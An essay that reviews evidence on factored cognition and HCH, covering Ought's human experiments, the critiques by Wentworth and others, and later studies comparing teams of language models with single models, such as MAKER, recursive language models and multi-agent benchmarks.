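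Elicit's users did split questions into parts. For instance, a manager deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising can forecast revenue with and without the ads. But she sees both forecasts and knows what they are for, so her success would be little evidence of how well workers do when each sees only one piece.

Stuhlmüller gave further reasons in August 2022, when Ought took questions from the public. He said choosing a task for the early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the mechanism to test. The team could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they couldn't easily tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings "seemed brittle" to him, and he doubted they would hold up in real use. A product gave the team a clearer idea of which research was likely to be useful.

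This describes the experiments fairly, but better tasks would have removed only some of the ambiguity. Ought also did not compare the groups with one person doing the same work alone, though it could have done so with its existing tasks.

Stuhlmüller saw a similar ambiguity in the two studies in which debate failed to help people with hard reading questions. In a comment collected in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, he wondered how much of the failure came from giving judges so little context and how much from incidental design choices. By 2022, few people seemed to be working on factored cognition. When a member of the public asked whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching it, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, was not sure. Stuhlmüller named three researchers elsewhere who were interested.

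### The infinite bureaucracy

Shortly before that question session, the alignment researcher John Wentworth had published a much harsher reading, which he called an uncharitable rant meant to convey his intuitions rather than his considered judgement. His evidence from Ought came from a participant in Relay, who had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, people kept repeating work, and progress mostly didn't accumulate. The participant said that eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth concluded that people had utterly failed to split the problems well, and that anyone who had worked in a company should have expected this.

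Ought's own account supports much of Wentworth's reading, including the time that players lost to reading notes. But players solved only four puzzles, and they built on each other's work over three turns to solve one of them, Prize Strings, so a lone solver can explain at most three. Relay also passed work from one player to the next instead of dividing it among the branches of a tree, and nobody had asked the players to break the puzzles into parts. Wentworth did not discuss the film study, in which workers saw isolated steps and did somewhat better than guessing.

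However, if one strong player did solve puzzles alone, the result counts against factored cognition when the group is compared with the best individual. The group would have succeeded only because that person was in it, and the other players' turns would have contributed nothing.

Wentworth based most of his case on ordinary organisations and described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Supporters of HCH often answer that its workers, unlike officials, are all trying to help. Wentworth replied that most officials are also decent people trying to help. In his view, large organisations work badly because coordination is difficult and there are few good places to divide a problem.

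Wentworth accepted that some problems divide well. An assembly line works because somebody has found where one person's job can end and another's begin. But such divisions are hard to find in problems that nobody has divided before, and he thought that anyone who could find them reliably would make a great deal of money. A scheme for making AI safe would need good divisions at every level of the tree, and he thought that one subproblem people couldn't split might ruin it.

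Wentworth compared this with a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. He expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer would, even though people have had centuries and strong reasons to improve such partnerships. This is plausible, but the standard is demanding because the owner who is also a lawyer has both kinds of knowledge. The pair would probably still do better than the owner working alone.

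A commenter who had worked on engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but that in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their knowledge overlaps heavily. The easiest way to solve a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and only someone who understands both would notice. He thought the project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth as long on it.

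The Relay players had the same problem of catching up, on a smaller scale. A tree avoids it only if most of its workers can do their part without understanding the project, and the commenter doubted that they could.

### Honest people who still fail to coordinate

Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, thought that Wentworth had generalised too quickly from companies to trees. In economists' models, organisations waste effort mostly because people have different interests, whereas workers in HCH share one set of goals and their labour is, in theory, free and unlimited. Dai asked why these advantages would still not be enough.

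Wentworth answered that people with the same goals still lack information about each other's work. For example, people can learn from a price how scarce something is, which is useful even if nobody is selfish. Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house early in the coronavirus pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely but still spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Most of the negotiation stopped once they agreed that each person could do as they liked and would pay the house a dollar for every "microcovid", a small unit of infection risk. Wei Dai replied that such negotiation takes labour, which HCH has in unlimited supply, whereas conflicts of interest may do a different kind of damage.

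Ought's experiments give Wentworth some support here. The Mosaic participants were volunteers who wanted the method to work, but they still couldn't settle how much of their time each worker should use, and a human manager struggled to assign their tasks. Coordination can therefore be poor even when no one is selfish. The experiments can't test the other half of Wei Dai's objection, because human labour was scarce in all of them.

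Wentworth also described a way for honest workers to spread bad ideas. Someone far down the tree ignores her question and instead argues for something she says the person at the top urgently needs to know. If the argument is gripping enough, each worker who reads it passes it up. In a tree with ten levels, nine people must each decide whether to pass on a message from the bottom. An ordinary aside that each of them passes on 10 per cent of the time would reach the top once in a billion cases, while a gripping one that each passes on 90 per cent of the time would get there in 39 per cent of cases. The messages that reach the top would be the ones people find hardest to leave out, whether or not they are true.

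Ought's trees were too small and shallow to show whether this happens. Christiano had worried about the same process in very large trees and proposed having the tree check its own work as a remedy.

### A tree that mostly checks

Another commenter built on that remedy in a separate exchange with Wentworth. He argued that the problems of bureaucracies show at most that HCH would be inefficient, which doesn't matter because nobody designed it to be efficient. It could spend more than 99 per cent of its effort on checking. Instead of splitting the question, the person at the top could pass it on unchanged to something like a scientific community, where many teams would try different approaches, criticise each other and fail more often than they succeeded.

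Wentworth thought this missed the kind of failure he had in mind. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either, so hiring judges doesn't help her. If she asks the wrong question, nobody below her can know what she meant to ask. He had often seen this in software companies, where a manager explains a whole problem in reasonable detail and the engineers still build the wrong thing. He also objected that supporters answered each new difficulty by saying what the people in HCH could do about it, and so came to rely on a long, unwritten list of things those people would have to get right.

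The commenter accepted that the list existed and said it was the reason for having humans in the system. He was fairly confident that a carefully chosen team would find what it needed. He claimed only that HCH might return that it couldn't solve a problem instead of giving a confident wrong answer. He conceded that the case was weaker for the systems that engineers would actually train, where such elaborate checking would be impractical.

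In the film study, checking helped when one judge noticed what others had missed, but not when the quotations misled everyone who read them. To catch those errors, extra checkers would have needed to see more of the review, which is closer to Wentworth's diagnosis. But Ought could not have come close to testing a tree devoted mostly to checking. If its sixty participants had spent 99 per cent of their combined 150 hours a week on checking, they would have had an hour and a half left for answering questions.

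### Failures that supporters expected

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed with Wentworth about what Relay had shown. Before anyone played it, he had predicted in writing that the ten-minute turns would slow people down by a factor of more than fifty on Shlegeris's puzzle about cubes. If one person needed five hours, the relay would need over 250 hours, or more than 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, though perhaps only because the fifth player would ignore the notes and work out the answer. Wentworth's participant described something close to this.

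A failure that both sides expected is only weak evidence for either side. Suppose a supporter of factored cognition had given Relay an 80 per cent chance of failing and a sceptic 95 per cent. Its failure would then favour the sceptic's view by a factor of only about 1.2.

Shah was optimistic because trees of AI systems differ from organisations. Identical copies of an AI system have less office politics, and they can all use a method that one of them has worked out, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted the point about methods, but said that if so much depended on it, researchers should make testing it on people a high priority. He knew of nobody but Ought who had done anything similar. Ought's staff had begun to design such methods in late 2019, but the experiments ended within months.

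Shah had given a similarly cautious reading to Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts about factored cognition. Harth put an 85 per cent probability on Ought failing to show that workers who didn't know the material, with at most thirty minutes each, could do anything like solve the hardest exercise in a textbook. Before writing the series, he would have said 50 to 60 per cent. Ought had already ended its human experiments when he made this prediction, so we can't judge whether he was right from the lack of such a demonstration.

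Shah didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises either, at least without further tricks, and he didn't think Ought had expected it. From early on, Ought had discussed ways to get much larger trees, such as storing answers to repeated questions and automating some of the splitting. When the experiments were still small, Stuhlmüller had said that larger ones would be necessary.

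This is a good defence of the 2018 results, since Mosaic could not yet reuse earlier steps and Ought had expected little evidence from either experiment. It is a weaker defence of the 2019 results. By then, Ought had dozens of practised participants, and in two months they couldn't settle what a reviewer thought of an album, which is a much easier question than a hard textbook exercise. The best remaining defence is that the game included an expert trying to mislead the judges, a problem that honest workers in a tree would not face.

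Harth also raised the more general difficulty that, on Shah's view, amplification could succeed even if people with limited time could never demonstrate it by solving the hardest exercise in a book they hadn't read. Shah agreed and added that Ought had tended to choose experiments whose success would help make a case for safety, rather than experiments whose failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work.

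That may be a sensible way to spend a small budget, but supporters still have to say what would change their minds. Shah gave part of an answer in his exchange with Wentworth, where he granted that enormous size is a reason for hope only if a larger group of fifteen-minute workers does at least slightly better than a smaller one. Researchers can test this with small groups. If accuracy stopped rising between five workers and fifty, that would be evidence against the idea, even though nobody could build a tree of a billion workers. Ought came closest to such a test when it split the film arguments one level further, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

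The extra work created by splitting could also count against the idea if it grew quickly with the length of the problem. In Mosaic, a ten-minute question took roughly twelve times as long when split. If that factor stays at twelve, a problem that takes one person 100 hours needs 1,200 hours, or eight weeks at Ought's 2019 pace. If the factor doubles whenever problems become ten times as long, the same problem needs about 8,200 hours, or more than a year. Experimenters could test whether the factor rises by comparing ten-minute and 100-minute questions, without running the long problem. Even a steep rise wouldn't refute HCH, which has unlimited workers, but it would make it much less likely that anyone could train a system to approximate it.

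### The person who thinks for a hundred years

Harth's own doubts about HCH came from looking at how one person thinks. When he multiplied 12 by 17 in his head, he thought of 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. Someone choosing a Christmas present does something similar when she asks herself what her friend's hobbies are, or what the friend has complained about lately. Harth concluded that people who think for a long time also split problems into smaller ones, so splitting can't be what distinguishes a tree from an individual.

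He compared a person who thinks for a hundred years with the worker at the top of a tree, who has perhaps one hour. The long thinker can switch between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer helps her choose a better question. The worker at the top of the tree gets much better answers, because many people have worked on them, but she has time to ask only a few questions.

Harth sketched a model of this in which every answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed proportion c. After t questions, understanding has grown by a factor of

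(1 + c)ᵗ

If each answer adds 10 per cent to the worker's understanding and she has time for twenty, her understanding grows 6.7-fold. If the long thinker gains only a thousandth as much from each question, she needs about 19,000 questions to catch up. At ten seconds each, that takes her 53 hours, which leaves almost the whole century. In this model, a hard enough question uses up the worker's time before she understands it, however good the answers from the workers below her are.

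Nobody has measured c, and the model assumes that the worker must choose her questions unaided. She could instead ask other workers which questions to ask, as Stuhlmüller had suggested. Harth doubted that this would help, because finding the right questions may be about as hard as solving the problem. He had started his own series with two drafts on the wrong subproblems, and realised this only by writing them.

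A new person could also take over whenever the top worker's time ran out, as Ought had once planned, and the questions and answers could continue for as long as necessary. This would raise Harth's other difficulty, that workers can pass on what they learn only as text. Skills learned from many examples are hard to write down, and workers may leave out something whose importance they don't recognise. Harth believed that one of the central ideas in his series had started as a footnote. If another worker had sent him only the finished answer to a question, it might not have included that footnote.

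Relay gives some evidence of how serious this is, because its players could switch between asking and answering for as long as new players joined. The longest chain had 41 players. Together they had more than four times as long as the organisers expected one programmer to need for even the slower puzzles, but their program still had a bug at the end.

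## Language models take the workers' places, 2018–2026

Ought's trees stayed small partly because people had to do all the work. Language models can take the workers' places at very little cost per question, and researchers started trying this while Ought was still recruiting volunteers. By 2025 they had run a chain of more than a million steps. They had also begun to compare a group with one worker who gets the whole problem and the same total effort, which Ought never did.

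### Small trees, 2018–2023

The 2018 amplification experiments by Christiano and colleagues included a task much like following one card through repeated shuffles. A rule determines where a card in each of 64 positions moves in one shuffle, and the model must work out where a given card will be after up to 63 shuffles. To follow a card through six shuffles, a hand-written program asks the model where the card will be after three, then where a card in that new position will be after three more. The model answers each question separately.

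The group of copies was always more accurate than one copy working alone, but only because Christiano and colleagues were training the single copy to imitate the group. Splitting questions took less expert input than training a model directly on correct answers. The amplified models needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, while direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. That would be a large advantage on problems that people can split into parts but can't solve.

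In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to split questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" The system searched Google for the answer to each part, combined the results, and got about 30 per cent of the questions right. In a second test, the model had to estimate quantities such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, which a person might do by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Its steps matched those of people 15 per cent of the time. Ought gave no score for GPT-2 answering questions without splitting them, so these tests don't show whether splitting helped.

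Two years later, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-3 summarise whole books. It summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book, much as the crowd workers in *Context Trees* had done. The model could take in only a few pages at once, so the researchers could not compare this method with a single copy summarising the whole book. People who had read the book usually wrote better summaries than the model did.

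Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) came closer to the right comparison. Staff wrote programs that answered questions about research papers through a series of model calls, then looked for the steps that went wrong and split them further. The finely split programs were more accurate than simpler ones. But the staff could see each whole problem and check the results against known answers, so they played the same role as the outside designers in crowd work.

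### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to complete a chain of 1,048,575 steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third. The solver moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, a single model that had to write out every move usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but its success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

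Meyerson and colleagues used twenty disks. Their system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for every move. Each call contains the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't move it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returns its move and the new positions, which go into the next call.

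This is a relay, not a tree, but its notes don't grow as the Relay players' notes did. Every worker receives just twenty disk positions and one move, because the strategy doesn't depend on anything earlier.

For every move, MAKER asks fresh copies of the model until one answer is k votes ahead of all others. If each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

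pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one call in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of a flawless chain without voting is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. A lead of four would give about the same chance for a chain a thousand times as long. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

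Like the calculation about film judges, this one assumes that the copies make independent mistakes. That was nearly true: when Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But one step in the full chain took 18 votes. Disk 2 was on top of the third peg, but some copies read the list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and moved disk 13 onto it. They wrote the resulting positions in two different ways, which split their votes between two wrong answers. If they had agreed, the correct answer would probably have taken even longer to win.

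MAKER also discards any answer that has the wrong format or runs past 750 tokens (word fragments). About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, often because the model had made an early mistake and then argued in circles. Discarding such answers removed some of the mistakes that several copies would otherwise have shared. Ought could have used a similar rule with people, such as leaving out judges who took unusually long over a simple step.

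MAKER clearly beat a single worker given the whole task, but not other machines, since a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately gave the workers a strategy, to separate carrying out a plan from coming up with one. In this respect MAKER is a much larger version of what Ought did with Affable, except that MAKER's workers sometimes make mistakes. The workers might have managed without help, because language models suggest this strategy most often when they aren't given one, but the Towers of Hanoi is a classic puzzle with a well-known solution.

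In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the workers decide how to split each problem. Some copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to divide it into two simpler problems, along with a rule for combining the answers. Other copies voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on each part down to a fixed depth. With enough voting, it solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six digits. Multiplication is an easy test because schoolbooks explain how to split it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important problems may have no such fine division, or none that anyone could feasibly find.

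### Texts too long to read at once

Mosaic's workers had too little time to read a passage of 500 to 750 words. Language models have a related difficulty with much longer texts. They can load a long document, but when they have to combine details from many parts of it, their answers get worse as the document gets longer.

The method in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, is close to Stuhlmüller's idea of pointers. The model writes code to open fragments of the document and extract the relevant parts, without loading the whole text. It puts subquestions to further copies of itself. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that the method still worked well on the OOLONG test with texts of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Models that read the whole text in one pass were much less accurate at that length than on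 shorter texts.

Some researchers now train models to work this way. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model opens a separate workspace for each subproblem and has access only to the text in its current workspace. When it finishes a subproblem, it returns only the answer to the workspace above. Stuhlmüller described nearly the same arrangement in 2018, with a different person in each workspace.

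The OOLONG result is better evidence for factored cognition than MAKER's, because the model chooses what to look for and generates its own subquestions. It is a version of the second comparison, in which one worker has the whole problem and ample time. However, the single worker here is weaker than that comparison requires, because a model that reads a long text in one pass can't take notes or go back over it as a person with plenty of time could.

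### Which tasks gain from splitting

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for a general rule about when teams of models outperform a single model. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including some of that year's leading models, on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team.

In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns subtasks to workers who don't communicate with one another, so the team is a two-level tree. Members of a decentralised team discuss the task, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some discussion. In an independent team, the members work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models and ordered from the tasks that were hardest for a single worker to the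 easiest.

| Tasks | One worker | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Jobs at a computer's command line | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |
| Routine office work | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |

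Only financial analysis gained much. In one example, one worker read the news and regulatory reports on a merger, another read the companies' official filings, and a third considered the merger's effect on the companies' operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. Each worker had a self-contained question and did not have to wait for another worker.

Every team did far worse than one worker at crafting in Minecraft, where each move changes what the player can do next. To make a stone wall, one worker looked up the recipe, put six blocks on a grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned one member to find the recipe and another to check the materials, which everyone could already see, and only the third member did anything necessary. Working as a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 per cent across all six sets of tasks and all four kinds of team.

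Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once one worker can complete about 45 per cent of the tasks. The evidence for this threshold is weak. They calculate it as the ratio of two coefficients in a statistical model, and the one that measures the effect of adding workers can't be distinguished from zero. The results in the table don't fit a simple threshold either. One worker did about equally well at financial analysis and command-line jobs, but teams did much better at the first and hardly any better at the second. Kim and colleagues argue more convincingly that the benefit of a team depends on whether the parts of a task can be done independently. By their measure, financial analysis and crafting were almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42), yet splitting the work helped with financial analysis and hurt performance at crafting.

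Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each model attempted only twenty of the software tasks, so the gap between one worker and the best team is about two attempts out of 160.

It is also unclear whether teams and single workers used the same amount of computation. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched the number of reasoning rounds and in another that they matched the number of tokens, but they also report that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as one worker. If teams did use more tokens, their poor results in Minecraft are stronger evidence against splitting the work, and their success in finance is weaker evidence for it.

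Some evidence suggests that a coordinator who checks the work limits the damage from mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate from records of the models' work that errors grew 17-fold in independent teams and about fourfold in centralised ones. But these estimates didn't help predict which teams would succeed once the statistical model included other factors. The task failure rate, a simpler measure, was about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for one worker.

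### One worker with the same budget

If a team of models uses more computing than a single model, its success may show only that more thinking helps. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore gave both sides the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while it reasons. This is the second comparison with the added condition that the group may not do more total work than the individual. Like Ought's question about Rutherford's schools, the questions required several facts in succession. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

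| Arrangement | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| A series of steps, each passing on its result | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Separate subtasks, then a combined answer | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Different roles, such as fact-finder and sceptic | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Two workers who debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Several separate attempts and a judge | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

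At 100 tokens, neither a single worker nor a team could reason usefully. At 1,000 tokens, a single worker beat every team on average. The team with separate subtasks, the closest to a tree, scored five points lower than the single worker. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, often did better on the harder set of questions when two copies debated.

The gaps may be smaller at 10,000 tokens partly because every worker has to use some of the tokens to get started. If four workers share 1,000 tokens and each uses 100 to restate the problem, they have 600 left for solving it, while one worker would have 900. With 10,000 tokens, four workers would have 9,600 left and one would have 9,900. This can't be the whole explanation, because models often stopped well before the limit. With a limit of 1,000, one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used fewer than 300 tokens. The team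 that worked in a series of steps used about twice as many and still got fewer answers right.

Tran and Kiela compared these two arrangements question by question. Of 1,175 questions, both answered 265 correctly and neither answered 714. Only the single worker was right on 124, and only the team was right on 72. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 461 right, or 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the single worker. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other names, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single worker had missed, but more often it drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single worker got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. Harth had worried that workers would leave out something important when they passed on their results, and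 these 23 cases look like examples of that.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect one worker to do at least as well. Let C be everything the single worker can see, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. If Pₑ stands for the lowest error rate that any method could achieve from the information given, then

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

An ideal worker who has C can always write the messages herself and then answer as the team would have. Splitting a problem can therefore lose information but can't add any.

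The argument is correct, but only about ideal workers who use everything they see. A large number contains all the information needed to find its factors, but people can't find them by looking at it. Someone with fifteen minutes can't read everything relevant to a hard problem, so a few short answers from a tree may give her more usable information than she could have found in the original documents.

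Tran and Kiela tested a version of this by damaging the text given to the models. The team that worked in steps did better than one worker when they masked 70 per cent of the tokens or replaced that share with random ones. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced the single worker's lead but didn't remove it, and when they deleted tokens, the team never clearly overtook the single worker. Splitting the work seems to help most when a worker can't tell which information to trust. The study covered only written questions, and its workers had no tools such as web search.

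*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares six multi-agent designs with a single worker, using the same tools and scoring for all. It measures token use as well as accuracy, because equally accurate designs can use very different numbers of tokens. Tran and Kiela mention that Anthropic, which builds multi-agent systems, has also attributed much of their apparent advantage to extra computing.

The amount of coordination needed also depends on the size of the team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's book about why adding programmers can delay a software project. In its experiments with models that develop applications, teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per worker. Larger teams used more per worker, so doubling a team beyond that size more than doubles the total number of tokens. These figures don't show whether the larger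 teams built better applications, which could justify the extra tokens.

### Research mathematics

Given enough time, a capable person could do most of the tasks so far. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is much harder. In May 2025, Epoch brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write problems for its most difficult part, Tier 4. One of them recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that these were supposed to be problems a professional would work on or give to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or an extremely gifted graduate student.

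A year later, Google's AI co-mathematician, a system built around the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48 per cent. The model scored 19 per cent by itself. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), the system investigates several approaches in parallel, makes its workers go through rounds of review, and gives them tools. Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress.

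The gain of 29 points is too large to be chance, as the margin of error is about 18. The score was also the highest on Tier 4 at the time, and the solved problems included three that no earlier system had solved. A group of workers was therefore ahead in May 2026 on the fourth comparison, with machines built in other ways. But several parallel investigations with repeated reviews presumably use far more computing than one attempt, so we can't conclude that the group would win with an equal budget. We also can't tell how much of the gain came from splitting up the work, because the reviews and tools may have contributed most of it.

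Both scores predate June 2026, when Epoch released a corrected set of problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, revised 135 of the 350 and removed 12. A system that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the May scores may be too low for both the co-mathematician and its base model.

A lead on the fourth comparison may also not last, because a tree has to outperform the best other system available. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, models solved 2 per cent of FrontierMath's problems when Epoch launched it in December 2024, and 10 to 25 per cent of its easier tiers within months. The co-mathematician's developers could replace its workers with a better model, but that model might solve nearly everything alone and leave the group little to add.

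### What carries over to people

Splitting a problem should create extra work for people as well as for language models, because someone has to write the subquestions, someone has to understand them, and someone has to combine the answers. Mosaic's participants spent hours on this work, and models use tokens for it. People in a tree would probably also do badly at tasks like crafting in Minecraft, where each step depends on the result of the one before.

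The findings about models' errors also apply to people, although the rates will differ. Like models, people lose correct answers when they pass on their work, and voting helps them only if they don't all make the same mistake. The copies of the model in MAKER rarely made the same mistake, but they were following a simple rule, whereas Ought's film judges had to interpret what a critic meant.

Language models don't start with the same knowledge as the human workers they replace. To explain what a person can't do in fifteen minutes, Ought used the question "What does a field theory look like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken?" Someone who has never studied that part of physics can't learn it in that time. A language model may be able to answer in a single call because it has already been trained on enormous amounts of text, including physics. So if a tree of models wrote Christiano's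 textbook on general relativity, we would still not know whether people who had never seen calculus could do the same in one-day sessions.

MAKER shows that a very long chain can work if its workers are reliable enough, but people would also be too slow to repeat the experiment. Each move in its puzzle has to wait for the last, so at one minute per move, people would need two years without a break. With at least three people voting on every move, they would work more than 52,000 hours in total. Ought's participants, at their 2019 pace of 150 hours a week, would have taken nearly seven years.

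Training also makes the comparison harder. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, setting problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarding the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Ought had in mind models that imitate people working short sessions. A model that learns from rewards may instead take steps that no person would, and it may have practised splitting problems far more often than any of Ought's participants could. If a tree of such models does well, it may be because of this practice and not because of the way the tree combines short pieces of work. This doubt applies less to MAKER, whose workers were small models without training in extended reasoning, but those workers also had the least to work out for themselves.
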